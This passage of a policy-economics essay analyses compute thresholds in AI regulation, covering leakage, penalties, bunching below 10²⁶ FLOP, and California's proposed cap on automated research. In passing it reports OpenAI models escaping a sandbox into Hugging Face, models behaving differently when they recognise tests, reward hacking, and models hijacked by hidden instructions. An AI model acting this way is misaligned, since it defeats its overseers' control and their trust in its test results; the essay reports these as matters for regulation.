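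The nearest AI equivalent would be to buy or withhold the chips that outside developers would use next. This would probably work less well because, unlike coal deposits, more chips can be made, and higher prices would encourage manufacturers to build more factories. The buyers would have to keep purchasing chips for as long as the rule lasted, unless they could also restrict chipmaking equipment.

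Expectations about future rules may also affect oil and AI differently. Hagem and Storrøsten (2019), in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage*, show that a credible announcement of future supply cuts delays emissions in other countries, probably because owners who expect oil to be scarce later keep some to sell then. An AI developer gains little by delaying a training run, because a model loses value as better ones appear. A developer that expects its rivals to face a rule next year has a reason to buy chips and hire staff now.

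### Safer runs and more dangerous replacements

The leakage rate counts every unit of training as equally harmful. The equivalent assumption is nearly true for oil, because burning 1,000 tonnes emits about 3,070 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whoever extracted it. In the figures Fæhn and colleagues use, extraction adds 90 tonnes in Norway and about 300 for most producers outside OPEC. A replacement barrel is therefore at most about 7% worse for the climate than a Norwegian one.

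AI models could differ far more, since a developer that tests its models and guards their parameters might be replaced by one that does neither. Let h be the expected harm from a unit of outside training relative to a unit of covered training, and let L be the leakage rate. A cut by covered developers then reduces total harm only if h × L is less than 1. With leakage of 71%, the cut does more harm than good once outside training is about 1.4 times as dangerous. With leakage of 5%, outside training would have to be more than 20 times as dangerous. This is the most worrying form of the replacement view because the rule would increase the danger, but it requires both high leakage and a real difference in safety.

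Kaplow's *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) analyses this problem for regulation in general. Exempt small firms may cause a disproportionate share of an industry's harm, partly because they don't have to follow the rules and partly because the exemption moves harmful activity towards them. In his model, regulated firms still cause some harm, at a different level from exempt ones. The best rule therefore depends on both how much safer it makes regulated firms and how much business they lose.

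For the same reason, a threshold rule can succeed without reducing the number of training runs. Suppose covered developers do 60 units of training and outside developers do 40, and each unit causes one unit of expected harm. A testing duty makes covered training 20% less harmful and leads covered developers to drop 5 units. Leakage is 71%, so outside developers add about 3.5 units. Total harm falls from 100 to about 87.5. Safer conduct accounts for 11 units of that reduction, and less training for only 1.5. If outside developers replaced all 5 lost units, total harm would still fall to 89.

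This is a serious objection to judging threshold rules by how much training they prevent. Most duties in the existing laws regulate conduct, and on these numbers their supporters needn't worry much about leakage. But the calculation assumes that the duty makes training safer, by 20% in the example. A safety framework whose contents the company chooses might do much less, and if the duty has no effect on safety, only the 1.5 is left.

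Older models of AI races support the idea that penalties can change developers' conduct, but they also show that penalties can do harm. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews models in which developers choose between a safe course and a faster, unsafe one, and successful strategies spread. In some conditions, developers choose speed even though society would be better off if everyone chose safety, and sanctions on unsafe behaviour help. In others, the benefits of faster innovation outweigh the danger, and punishing unsafe behaviour slows down useful work. A rule that makes training runs safer can therefore still be a mistake, depending on how dangerous one thinks the runs are.

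### Delay and the first arrival of a capability

Trained models differ from coal and oil after production. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost and serve millions of customers with it. If the developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them, others can copy the model too. One training run can therefore be enough to create a dangerous capability. The date that capability first exists can matter more than how much training takes place.

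The leakage formula also assumes that a cut by one group doesn't affect the other group's ability to produce. That is true of Norway and other oil producers. But AI followers that copy the leaders would become less productive too, so total progress could fall by more than the leaders' own cut.

A second formula takes this into account. Let d be the number of months by which a rule delays the leading developer, and g its lead, the number of months before an uncovered follower would reach the same capability. Let f be follower dependence, the share of the leader's delay that passes on to the follower. Count time from the month in which the leader would have reached the capability without the rule. With the rule, the leader gets there in month d. The follower, originally due in month g, gets there in month g + fd. The capability first exists when the earlier of the two arrives, so the delay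 in first arrival is:

min(d, g + fd)

Suppose the rule delays the leader by 12 months and its lead is 4.

| Follower dependence, f | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Delay in first arrival | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 12 | Month 4 | 4 months | Follower, by 8 months |
| 0.5 | Month 12 | Month 10 | 10 months | Follower, by 2 months |
| 1 | Month 12 | Month 16 | 12 months | Leader, by 4 months |

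If the follower doesn't depend on the leader at all, the rule delays the capability by exactly the length of the lead. A stricter rule adds no further delay, because the follower arrives in month 4 whether the leader waits one year or five. If dependence is one half, holding the leader back for 12 months delays the capability by 10. Sacks and the AI Futures Project could agree on every other number and still disagree about China because they assume different values for f, the follower's dependence on the leader.

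The last column matters as much as the delay, because in the middle row the first developer to gain the new capability is one that the rule doesn't cover. Whether ten extra months of preparation are worth that depends on how people use them and how careful that developer is. There is some reason to worry that it would be less careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether countries would agree to stop short of superintelligence, observes that a country well ahead can pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

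The leader still arrives first, or ties, as long as its delay d is no more than g / (1 − f), where g is its lead and f is the dependence. With a lead of 4 months and dependence of one half, the limit is 8 months. Up to that limit, each month of delay for the leader delays the capability by a month. Beyond it, the follower arrives first, and each further month of delay for the leader delays the capability by only half a month. Raising the leader's delay from 8 months to 12 therefore delays the capability by 2 more months.

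A single short wait looks fairly safe on this reckoning. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed is shorter than the four-month lead in the example, so it would delay the capability by its full length even with no follower dependence. But if f is zero, a three-month wait reduces a four-month lead to one month, and a second wait then delays first arrival by only one more month unless the leader has rebuilt its lead in between. A rule that applied to every new generation of models could therefore use up the lead even though each wait was short.

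The formula is a simplification. When there are many followers, the relevant one is the uncovered developer that would arrive first, which need not be the largest or most advanced today. Dependence may also shrink as the delay continues, if followers start doing their own research, funded by customers or investors who have lost patience with the leader. It could even become negative if the rule made the follower faster than it would otherwise have been. The actual lead and dependence have to be estimated from evidence, much of which concerns open-weight models.

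The follower might also choose to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm's capability depends only on its own past work, so f = 0. By the formula above, a pause by the leader should gain no more time than the length of its lead.

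They show that it can gain more. In the pacing strategy, a follower develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it if safety research isn't too far behind. Afterwards, neither goes faster than safety research allows, because each fears the disaster. Whether this is stable depends on the size of the risk. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, and safety research moves at a fraction v of the firms' top speed. If firms base their choices only on the current position, permanent pacing by both is impossible when the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − v)(α − β). Racing by both is unstable when the rate is above (1 − v)α. Between the two values, both outcomes are possible.

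In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, so the two values are 0.5 and 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.9. A leader with a small lead can then slow down and start a lasting truce if its rival will also stop after catching up. But if the rival will race whatever happens, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. Two firms in identical circumstances could therefore either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

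The model is about voluntary restraint, and a law that forced only the leader to slow down would not determine what the follower did next. The follower might stop once it had caught up if it took the danger seriously and expected the leader to keep pace with safety afterwards, but it would carry on if it thought the danger was small. The model also assumes that both firms have the same information about the risk, which seems doubtful for Sacks and Amodei, and even more so for Washington and Beijing. Because the model contains no data, it shows that a follower could restrain itself but not that this is likely.

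Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals can see a firm's models only after a fixed lag, when it deploys them, a firm that breaks the truce can build a larger lead before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough. Besides exposing careless companies, disclosure duties could therefore help sustain pacing, provided the disclosures cover models in internal use and competitors can see them.

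### Penalties and runs just below the line

So far, covered developers have obeyed the rule. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the standard account of when people do in an article first published in 1968. According to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance of punishment, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company that cares only about expected money, this becomes a simple condition. Let b be the gain from breaking the rule, q the probability of a penalty and F its size. The penalty deters the company if:

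qF > b

If a breach saves $20 million and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty must exceed $40 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not outweigh those savings for a single violation even if the state caught every offender. Companies may still comply for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or stricter laws later.

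A regulator can raise either the probability (q) or the size (F) of the penalty. Becker shows that the better choice depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If the probability doubles and the penalty halves, the expected penalty, qF, stays the same, and a company that is indifferent to risk behaves as before. An offender who likes risk responds more to the probability, and one who dislikes it responds more to the size. Catching offenders also costs the government money, while a larger fine costs it little. For ordinary crime, this is an argument for rare but heavy penalties. Very large training runs may be an exception because they are few and hard to hide, which allows a high q without great expense. Setting F is more likely to be the difficulty, because a fine large enough to matter to one of the largest companies could exceed everything a small one owns.

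*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to rules that require developers to make their models more open. In the paper's analysis, a developer opens its model just enough to comply if the penalty is large relative to the openness required. Otherwise it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. The minimum effective penalty rises in proportion to the openness required, so a strict rule with a weak penalty can achieve less than a modest rule with the same penalty. Below that minimum, a higher penalty costs the developer more but doesn't make the model more open. If both the penalty and the requirement are too high, the developer doesn't release the model at all.

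Becker's condition is about whether developers break a rule, and they can comply with many rules without training any less. If the rule is a disclosure duty, a penalty that satisfies the condition leads developers to produce more documents and perhaps take more care. If the rule is a cap, the same penalty leads covered developers to do fewer or smaller training runs, and leakage and follower dependence determine how much total training worldwide changes. When a cap's penalty is too weak, the leading developers carry on training as before, so there is nothing for others to replace.

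A developer can also obey the law by staying just under the threshold. Let V(C) be the profit it expects from a run of size C, before compliance costs. It would like a run of size C*, which lies above the threshold T. Crossing the threshold costs K. The developer stops just below the line if the profit it gives up by shrinking the run is smaller than the cost of compliance:

V(C*) − V(T) < K

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and compliance costs $20 million. A company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might lose $8 million in profit by shrinking it to stay below the threshold, so it does. A company that planned 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might lose $500 million by shrinking its run, so it pays to comply. If many companies make the first choice, their runs bunch just below the threshold. This affects only companies that would otherwise have been slightly above it, not the leaders, whose runs are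 far larger. The affected models become only slightly weaker, and they may not be weaker at all if the companies also find ways to get more out of the same compute, as Ball expects.

Firms do behave this way under some environmental rules. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, studied California's emission permit market, which exempts companies that emit less than a threshold amount. About 40% of firms qualified for the exemption, and a significant number clustered near the threshold after the rule took effect. Unlike a company that cuts its emissions, one that shrinks a training run to avoid regulation also gives up some of the capability it hoped to sell.

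Bunching just below a threshold isn't always bad for the public. Kaplow finds that a firm's incentive to reduce its output in order to become exempt can be too weak as well as too strong. A firm that shrinks to escape regulation may cause more harm per unit of output, but it also produces less. A developer that drops from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to just under 10²⁶ FLOP trains a somewhat smaller model without having to test it or publish anything about it. Whether that is better than a slightly larger, regulated model depends on how much the duties improve safety. Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold.

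## Where the line is drawn: training runs, companies or capabilities

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it include the dangerous ones. Ball argues that it will increasingly miss them because developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. In December 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, provided some evidence for this from inside the company, although the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

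### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, posted that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude needs, that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, and that some used much less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and thought progress could speed up even without much larger runs as AI takes on more of the research.

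McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and no accounting method, so it isn't clear whether his totals include, for example, the compute used to produce synthetic training data. No outsider appears to have checked them. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's pace of development that autumn. McCandlish's description of what METR saw, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), mentions benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but not the compute of any run. "Most" is also imprecise because it counts releases. A company that releases several small models for each large one could truthfully say the same even if its largest model were far above the line.

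Anthropic has an interest in the answer too. It wants Congress to adopt a lower threshold, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a reputation for efficiency valuable. But McCandlish conceded that the disclosure helps competitors, and the disclosure fits what the company said before. In a note from early 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The company added that future models would be much bigger, though if they were, most of them still stayed under the line.

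Sacks's figure for the leading models, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is more than ten times higher. The two statements are compatible if Sacks meant the largest models and McCandlish meant the typical Claude release. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. If the largest was then at 2.5 × 10²⁶, fourfold annual growth would take its successor to 10²⁷ a year later, so Sacks's figure is plausible for the largest models, though it too has no published accounting behind it.

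The difference matters for the dispute over small companies. A threshold of 10²⁵ is one-hundredth of Sacks's figure, but more than a tenth of the compute needed for any frontier model that takes less than 10²⁶. Developers just above the threshold may therefore be closer to the leaders than he suggests.

Anthropic could still fall under California's law despite McCandlish's statement, because a single model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to bring a company of its size under the heavier duties. But the company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model that is itself above that threshold. It can therefore release a more efficient model with the same abilities, trained below the threshold, without a report.

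He also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for a gap in how one 2026 incident was regulated. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a popular repository for open-source AI tools, and California's law did not require the company to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The threshold may not be the reason. McCandlish says Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so he presumably doesn't know how much compute those models took. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, much of which depends on death or injury, is at least as likely an explanation, and lowering the threshold alone would not change that definition.

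### Why compute and capability drift apart

Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but they are a weaker guide to what the model can do after further training. OpenAI and Anthropic argued over this in the same week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed pre-training loss as a speed limit for the whole industry. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the error that remains at the end. (Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls the measure perplexity, another way of expressing the same error.) IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with figures for several generations of models. He compared the loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

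| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well but differed widely in capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below o1 and o3. A limit on loss, which measures prediction error, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan works for a rival of OpenAI and used his own company's index, but the gaps in capability are too wide for bias to explain much of them.

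Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the developer rewards the model for solving problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. This took little compute at first, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI, a research institute, published with writers from Google DeepMind. Pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. OpenAI then produced o1, probably from GPT-4o, with extra training that likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had a similar result with R1-Zero, whose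 score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Ball pointed out that part of o1's improvement came from compute at the time of use. Software around the model also matters. Claude Code, for example, makes Claude a much better programmer without more training by giving it access to files and programming tools. The laws don't count either contribution, and could hardly do so in advance, since a user can decide years later how long to let a model work.

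The state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning, so a threshold on total training compute is a better measure than pre-training loss. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to make up most of the total soon, because developers were increasing it tenfold every three to five months. It cannot keep growing that fast once it is the largest part of the compute budget. Further gains from reinforcement learning would then again require visibly more total compute, and compute might track capability more closely than it did in 2024 and 2025. However, a FLOP of reinforcement learning may continue to add more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, and the laws count them equally.

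Total compute can fall from one generation to the next. Another analysis from the same institute, *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. The company appears to have chosen a smaller base model and put more effort into the later stages of training. The analysis expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, since the quickest gains from this shift would run out. McCandlish says outside estimates of this kind tend to be too high for Claude, but this one concerns which of two models used more compute rather than an exact figure.

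### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability even if the balance between training stages stays the same. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to dividing the compute needed by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

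If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the number of years before a 10²⁶ capability costs 10²⁵ is:

t = ln 10 / ln a

| Annual fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the interval) | 47 months |
| 3 times (near the central estimate) | 25 months |
| 5.3 times (fast end) | 17 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |

California adopted its 10²⁶ threshold in September 2025. A capability that needed exactly that much compute then would need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ by early December 2026 if the requirement fell threefold a year, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it fell sixfold. In either case, a developer could now train a model with that capability while staying well below the threshold.

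Sixfold is slightly faster than Ho and colleagues' interval allows, but it isn't an extreme assumption. Their tests measure text prediction, so they miss most of what reinforcement learning adds, and their data end in 2023. The usual figures may also be too high for some developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small models and could account for only a small part of the gains found in earlier work. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. They conclude that small models improved far more slowly than assumed.

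This weakens Ball's argument a little. If efficiency gains are largest at large scale, they help the leaders more than a start-up with few chips, which then can't count on reaching last year's frontier with a tenth of the compute. The start-up can still copy a stronger model's outputs, which is a different route from better algorithms.

While old capabilities become cheaper, the largest runs also grow, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) at GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, forecast the number of models above different thresholds. They projected how much compute the world would spend on AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided it among models of different sizes following the pattern of earlier years. They expected each year to add more models than the year before, bringing the totals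 by the end of 2028 to between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (90% intervals).

These figures count models rather than companies, and one large developer may account for dozens. They also rest partly on outsiders' estimates of past training runs. If other developers' runs fall as far below those estimates as Anthropic says its own do, fewer models will cross each threshold. A regulator could have too many models to examine and still miss a dangerous one below the threshold, because growth in the number of models above it doesn't measure how capable the more efficient models below it have become.

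### What belongs in the count

A law also has to define which computing operations count towards a model's total. The simplest definition counts only the compute used in the developer's own training run, but modern models depend on other models in several ways. A developer may train a small "student" on the outputs of a larger "teacher", use one model to write training data for another, or train a separate reward model to score answers during reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had models write entire practice environments, including the tasks and the scoring criteria.

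The choice of definition can move a model across both thresholds. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on text that took another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate, from a teacher that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train:

| What the rule counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also the generation of its data | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

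The EU's approach is closest to the second row because its recital includes synthetic data, which the state laws don't mention. Counting the teacher's training compute as well would better reflect where the student's ability came from. But it would also put a university's small experiment in the same class as a frontier model whenever the researchers used a frontier model's outputs, and it would count the teacher's training again for every student.

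Counting more uses of compute doesn't necessarily make the total a better guide. Epoch AI points out that researchers know little about how much each use adds to capability, and even less about how the uses interact. A complete total that gives a FLOP of data generation the same weight as a FLOP of reasoning training may still be a poor measure of the model's capability.

Senate Bill 53 is somewhat unclear about how it treats companies that alter another developer's model. Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in 2024, was clearer because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, a company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model would have taken on the bill's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to do so.

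### Bunching just below the threshold

Under the condition derived earlier, a company will shrink a run if the lost profit is less than the cost of compliance. Some of the best evidence that businesses make this kind of trade-off comes from France. A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow stricter procedures for redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data from 1995 to 2007 to show that firms clustered just below this threshold, with far more at 49 employees than at 50.

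From the shape of that cluster, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to society was 3.4% of GDP, compared with 1.3% if wages were fully flexible. The loss is larger because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost, and some people lose their jobs. So a modest burden was enough to produce visible bunching, even though a firm that stays at 49 employees gives up the chance to grow.

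Firms pay for both employees and compute, and can sometimes do without a little more of either, whereas hardly any company wants to turn away paying customers. The French case is therefore a closer parallel to a compute threshold than to a revenue threshold. But the French firms near the threshold were small, and the new duties took up a noticeable part of their budgets. A developer near 10²⁶ FLOP is already spending tens of millions of dollars on training, perhaps more, and the state disclosure duties are light by comparison.

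Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI, and it would be difficult to make one. The French study used records of every firm in the country, with exact employee counts, whereas there may be fewer than 150 models above 10²⁶ by 2028. Developers also rarely disclose their compute, and outside estimates off by a factor of two would blur any cluster.

McCandlish's disclosure isn't evidence of bunching, because companies avoiding a rule would stop just under 10²⁶, and Anthropic says some of its models are far below it. Anthropic would also have had little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower if it wanted to stay under the line. And Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was under 10²⁶, came out months before California passed its law. The more natural explanation is that training now takes less compute, though figures for each model could still show a cluster just under the line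 that can't be seen from the word "most".

A limit could change how developers train as well as how much. Kaplan warns that a cap on pre-training alone might lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning. This shift might be more dangerous, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's own automated tests, models with larger pre-training scored lower for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes such scores hard to interpret. His warning applies mainly to pre-training limits, because a threshold on total training compute also counts reinforcement learning.

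### Revenue and research spending

The California State Assembly's analysis of Senate Bill 53 explains the revenue test as a way to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also leaves the gap described earlier for well-funded companies with few customers. Anthropic's June 2026 plan, its Advanced AI Framework, partly closes this gap, because its 10²⁵ threshold also applies to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue. The following cases are invented, but they show how the two rules would differ:

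| Developer and model | California's law | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion AI revenue; model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No duties for this model | Covered |
| $50 million revenue, $2 billion research; model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Light duties | Covered |
| $50 million revenue, $300 million research; model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Light duties | Not covered |
| $50 million revenue, $300 million research; model of 5 × 10²⁴, as capable as the first | No duties | Not covered |

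McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the range the change affects. This at least partly answers Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, because the plan would add duties for Anthropic's own models and would not cover the small company in the third row. It doesn't settle what happens when that company grows.

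The bottom row should worry people who fear replacement, because neither rule covers the model even though it is as capable as the large company's. DeepSeek came close to being a real example in 2025. Its latest models were below 10²⁶, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found them far easier to hijack, with hidden instructions that take control of them, than similar American models, as the Carnegie Endowment reports. A test of company size is a reasonable way to decide who can bear the cost of a duty, but it is a very poor guide to what a model can do.

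Lawmakers could combine more criteria. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or AI revenue, training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also sets a separate requirement for the capability of the systems. A major developer would find it hard to escape all of these criteria by becoming more efficient. But a company's status may then depend on several figures that change every quarter and that outsiders can't easily verify.

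An alternative is to keep the rule simple and revise it often. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the Department of Technology may advise legislators on whom the law should cover. The department will report every year from 2027, and on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page it invites the public to comment on the definitions of a frontier model and both kinds of developer. But legislators removed a provision allowing the Attorney General to adjust the definition, so each revision needs a new statute. If progress were sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to a sixth between annual reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the choice of companies as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

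### Capability tests

If the concern is what a model can do, the obvious trigger is a test of its capabilities. Kaplan prefers measuring capabilities after all training is complete, along with testing whether a model can evade monitoring and checking how much AI is speeding up research. If both models were tested, such a trigger would treat the first and last developers in the table alike.

But capabilities can be tested only once they appear, during training or later, whereas a developer knows a run's planned compute before it starts. Companies' own safety policies deal with this by scheduling tests. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes commitments to test during training, before release and afterwards, and to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. A law could require the same, but a regulator would need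 to know which unfinished models to examine.

A model's test result also depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a task in one minute may solve it in ten hours, or with good tools. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, therefore wants laboratories to publish scores along with the time, cost or amount of text the model used. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *AI #172*, thinks a safety test should use the best available tools and as much compute as continues to improve the result. Companies say in their policies that they intend to draw out a model's full abilities, but he regards their failure to do so in practice as a major weakness of their published results. A legal threshold such as 50% on some test would mean little unless the law also specified the time, tools and compute to be used. Models that recognise a test and behave differently add to the uncertainty.

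Independent testers may also be reluctant to annoy the companies that hire them. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. That would help with bias, but there are still too few qualified evaluators to examine every large developer in depth, according to Wiblin's 2026 essay for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. This shortage is one reason to use a simpler measure to decide which models evaluators examine first.

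### California's proposed cap on automated research

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for a much stricter California law. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed evaluators would oversee developers throughout training and deployment. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, before court review, but would have to be the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most serious incidents. According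 to Wiblin, they would also have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This would cover an event such as the Hugging Face break-in without changing the compute threshold.

The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Companies would report to the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. This would be an actual cap, which none of the existing laws contains, but it would limit an activity across the whole company rather than the size of a training run. A company could therefore comply while training a model of 10²⁸ FLOP, and might exceed the cap even if it trained only small models.

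The cap would therefore address McCandlish's worry more directly than a lower training threshold would. If AI systems find the algorithms that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, limiting the compute those systems use should slow that reduction. It might also slow followers, to the extent that they learn from the leaders' methods.

A cap on the share of compute used for automated research still lets the amount of research grow. If the limit is 20% and a company doubles its total computing power, it may also double the compute it uses for automated research. If its AI researchers also become twice as productive per FLOP, the company gets four times as much research under the same limit. Lifland and colleagues propose a tighter limit, which would allow as little as 5% of compute for everything other than serving customers and safety research. Their limit would include research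 that humans direct, which California's would not.

The plan also depends on how the law defines AI research. The same AI system might write ordinary software and improve a training program, and safety research uses many of the same tools as capability research. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, says the law will need a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work. He also expects companies to argue in court that parts of the law violate free speech or due process, or reach beyond the state's borders.

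For now the recommendations have no legal force. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to act. But when he welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, not the cap. If legislators adopt the cap in 2027 through an ordinary law, it would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect when signed, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended.

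In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act takes a similar approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Those inputs could presumably include compute, but the draft doesn't set a fixed number that better algorithms would make obsolete. CAISI would have to choose and justify the limits, which gives companies more to dispute than a fixed line would. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

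### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler can answer much of this, because they proposed compute only as a first filter. On that view, the o1 and o3 figures don't refute the use of a threshold, because a filter doesn't have to rank models in the right order. Missing a dangerous model is also a worse error than selecting a harmless one, because the dangerous model goes unexamined, while the developer of the harmless one only pays for some unnecessary tests.

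Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI reaches a similar position, partly because training compute can be compared across companies. New capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. McCandlish's disclosure weakens that prediction if efficient Claude models reached the frontier before larger ones, but he didn't say which models he meant. His evidence counts more against the figure of 10²⁶ than against filtering by compute, and his company still wants a compute threshold in its plan.

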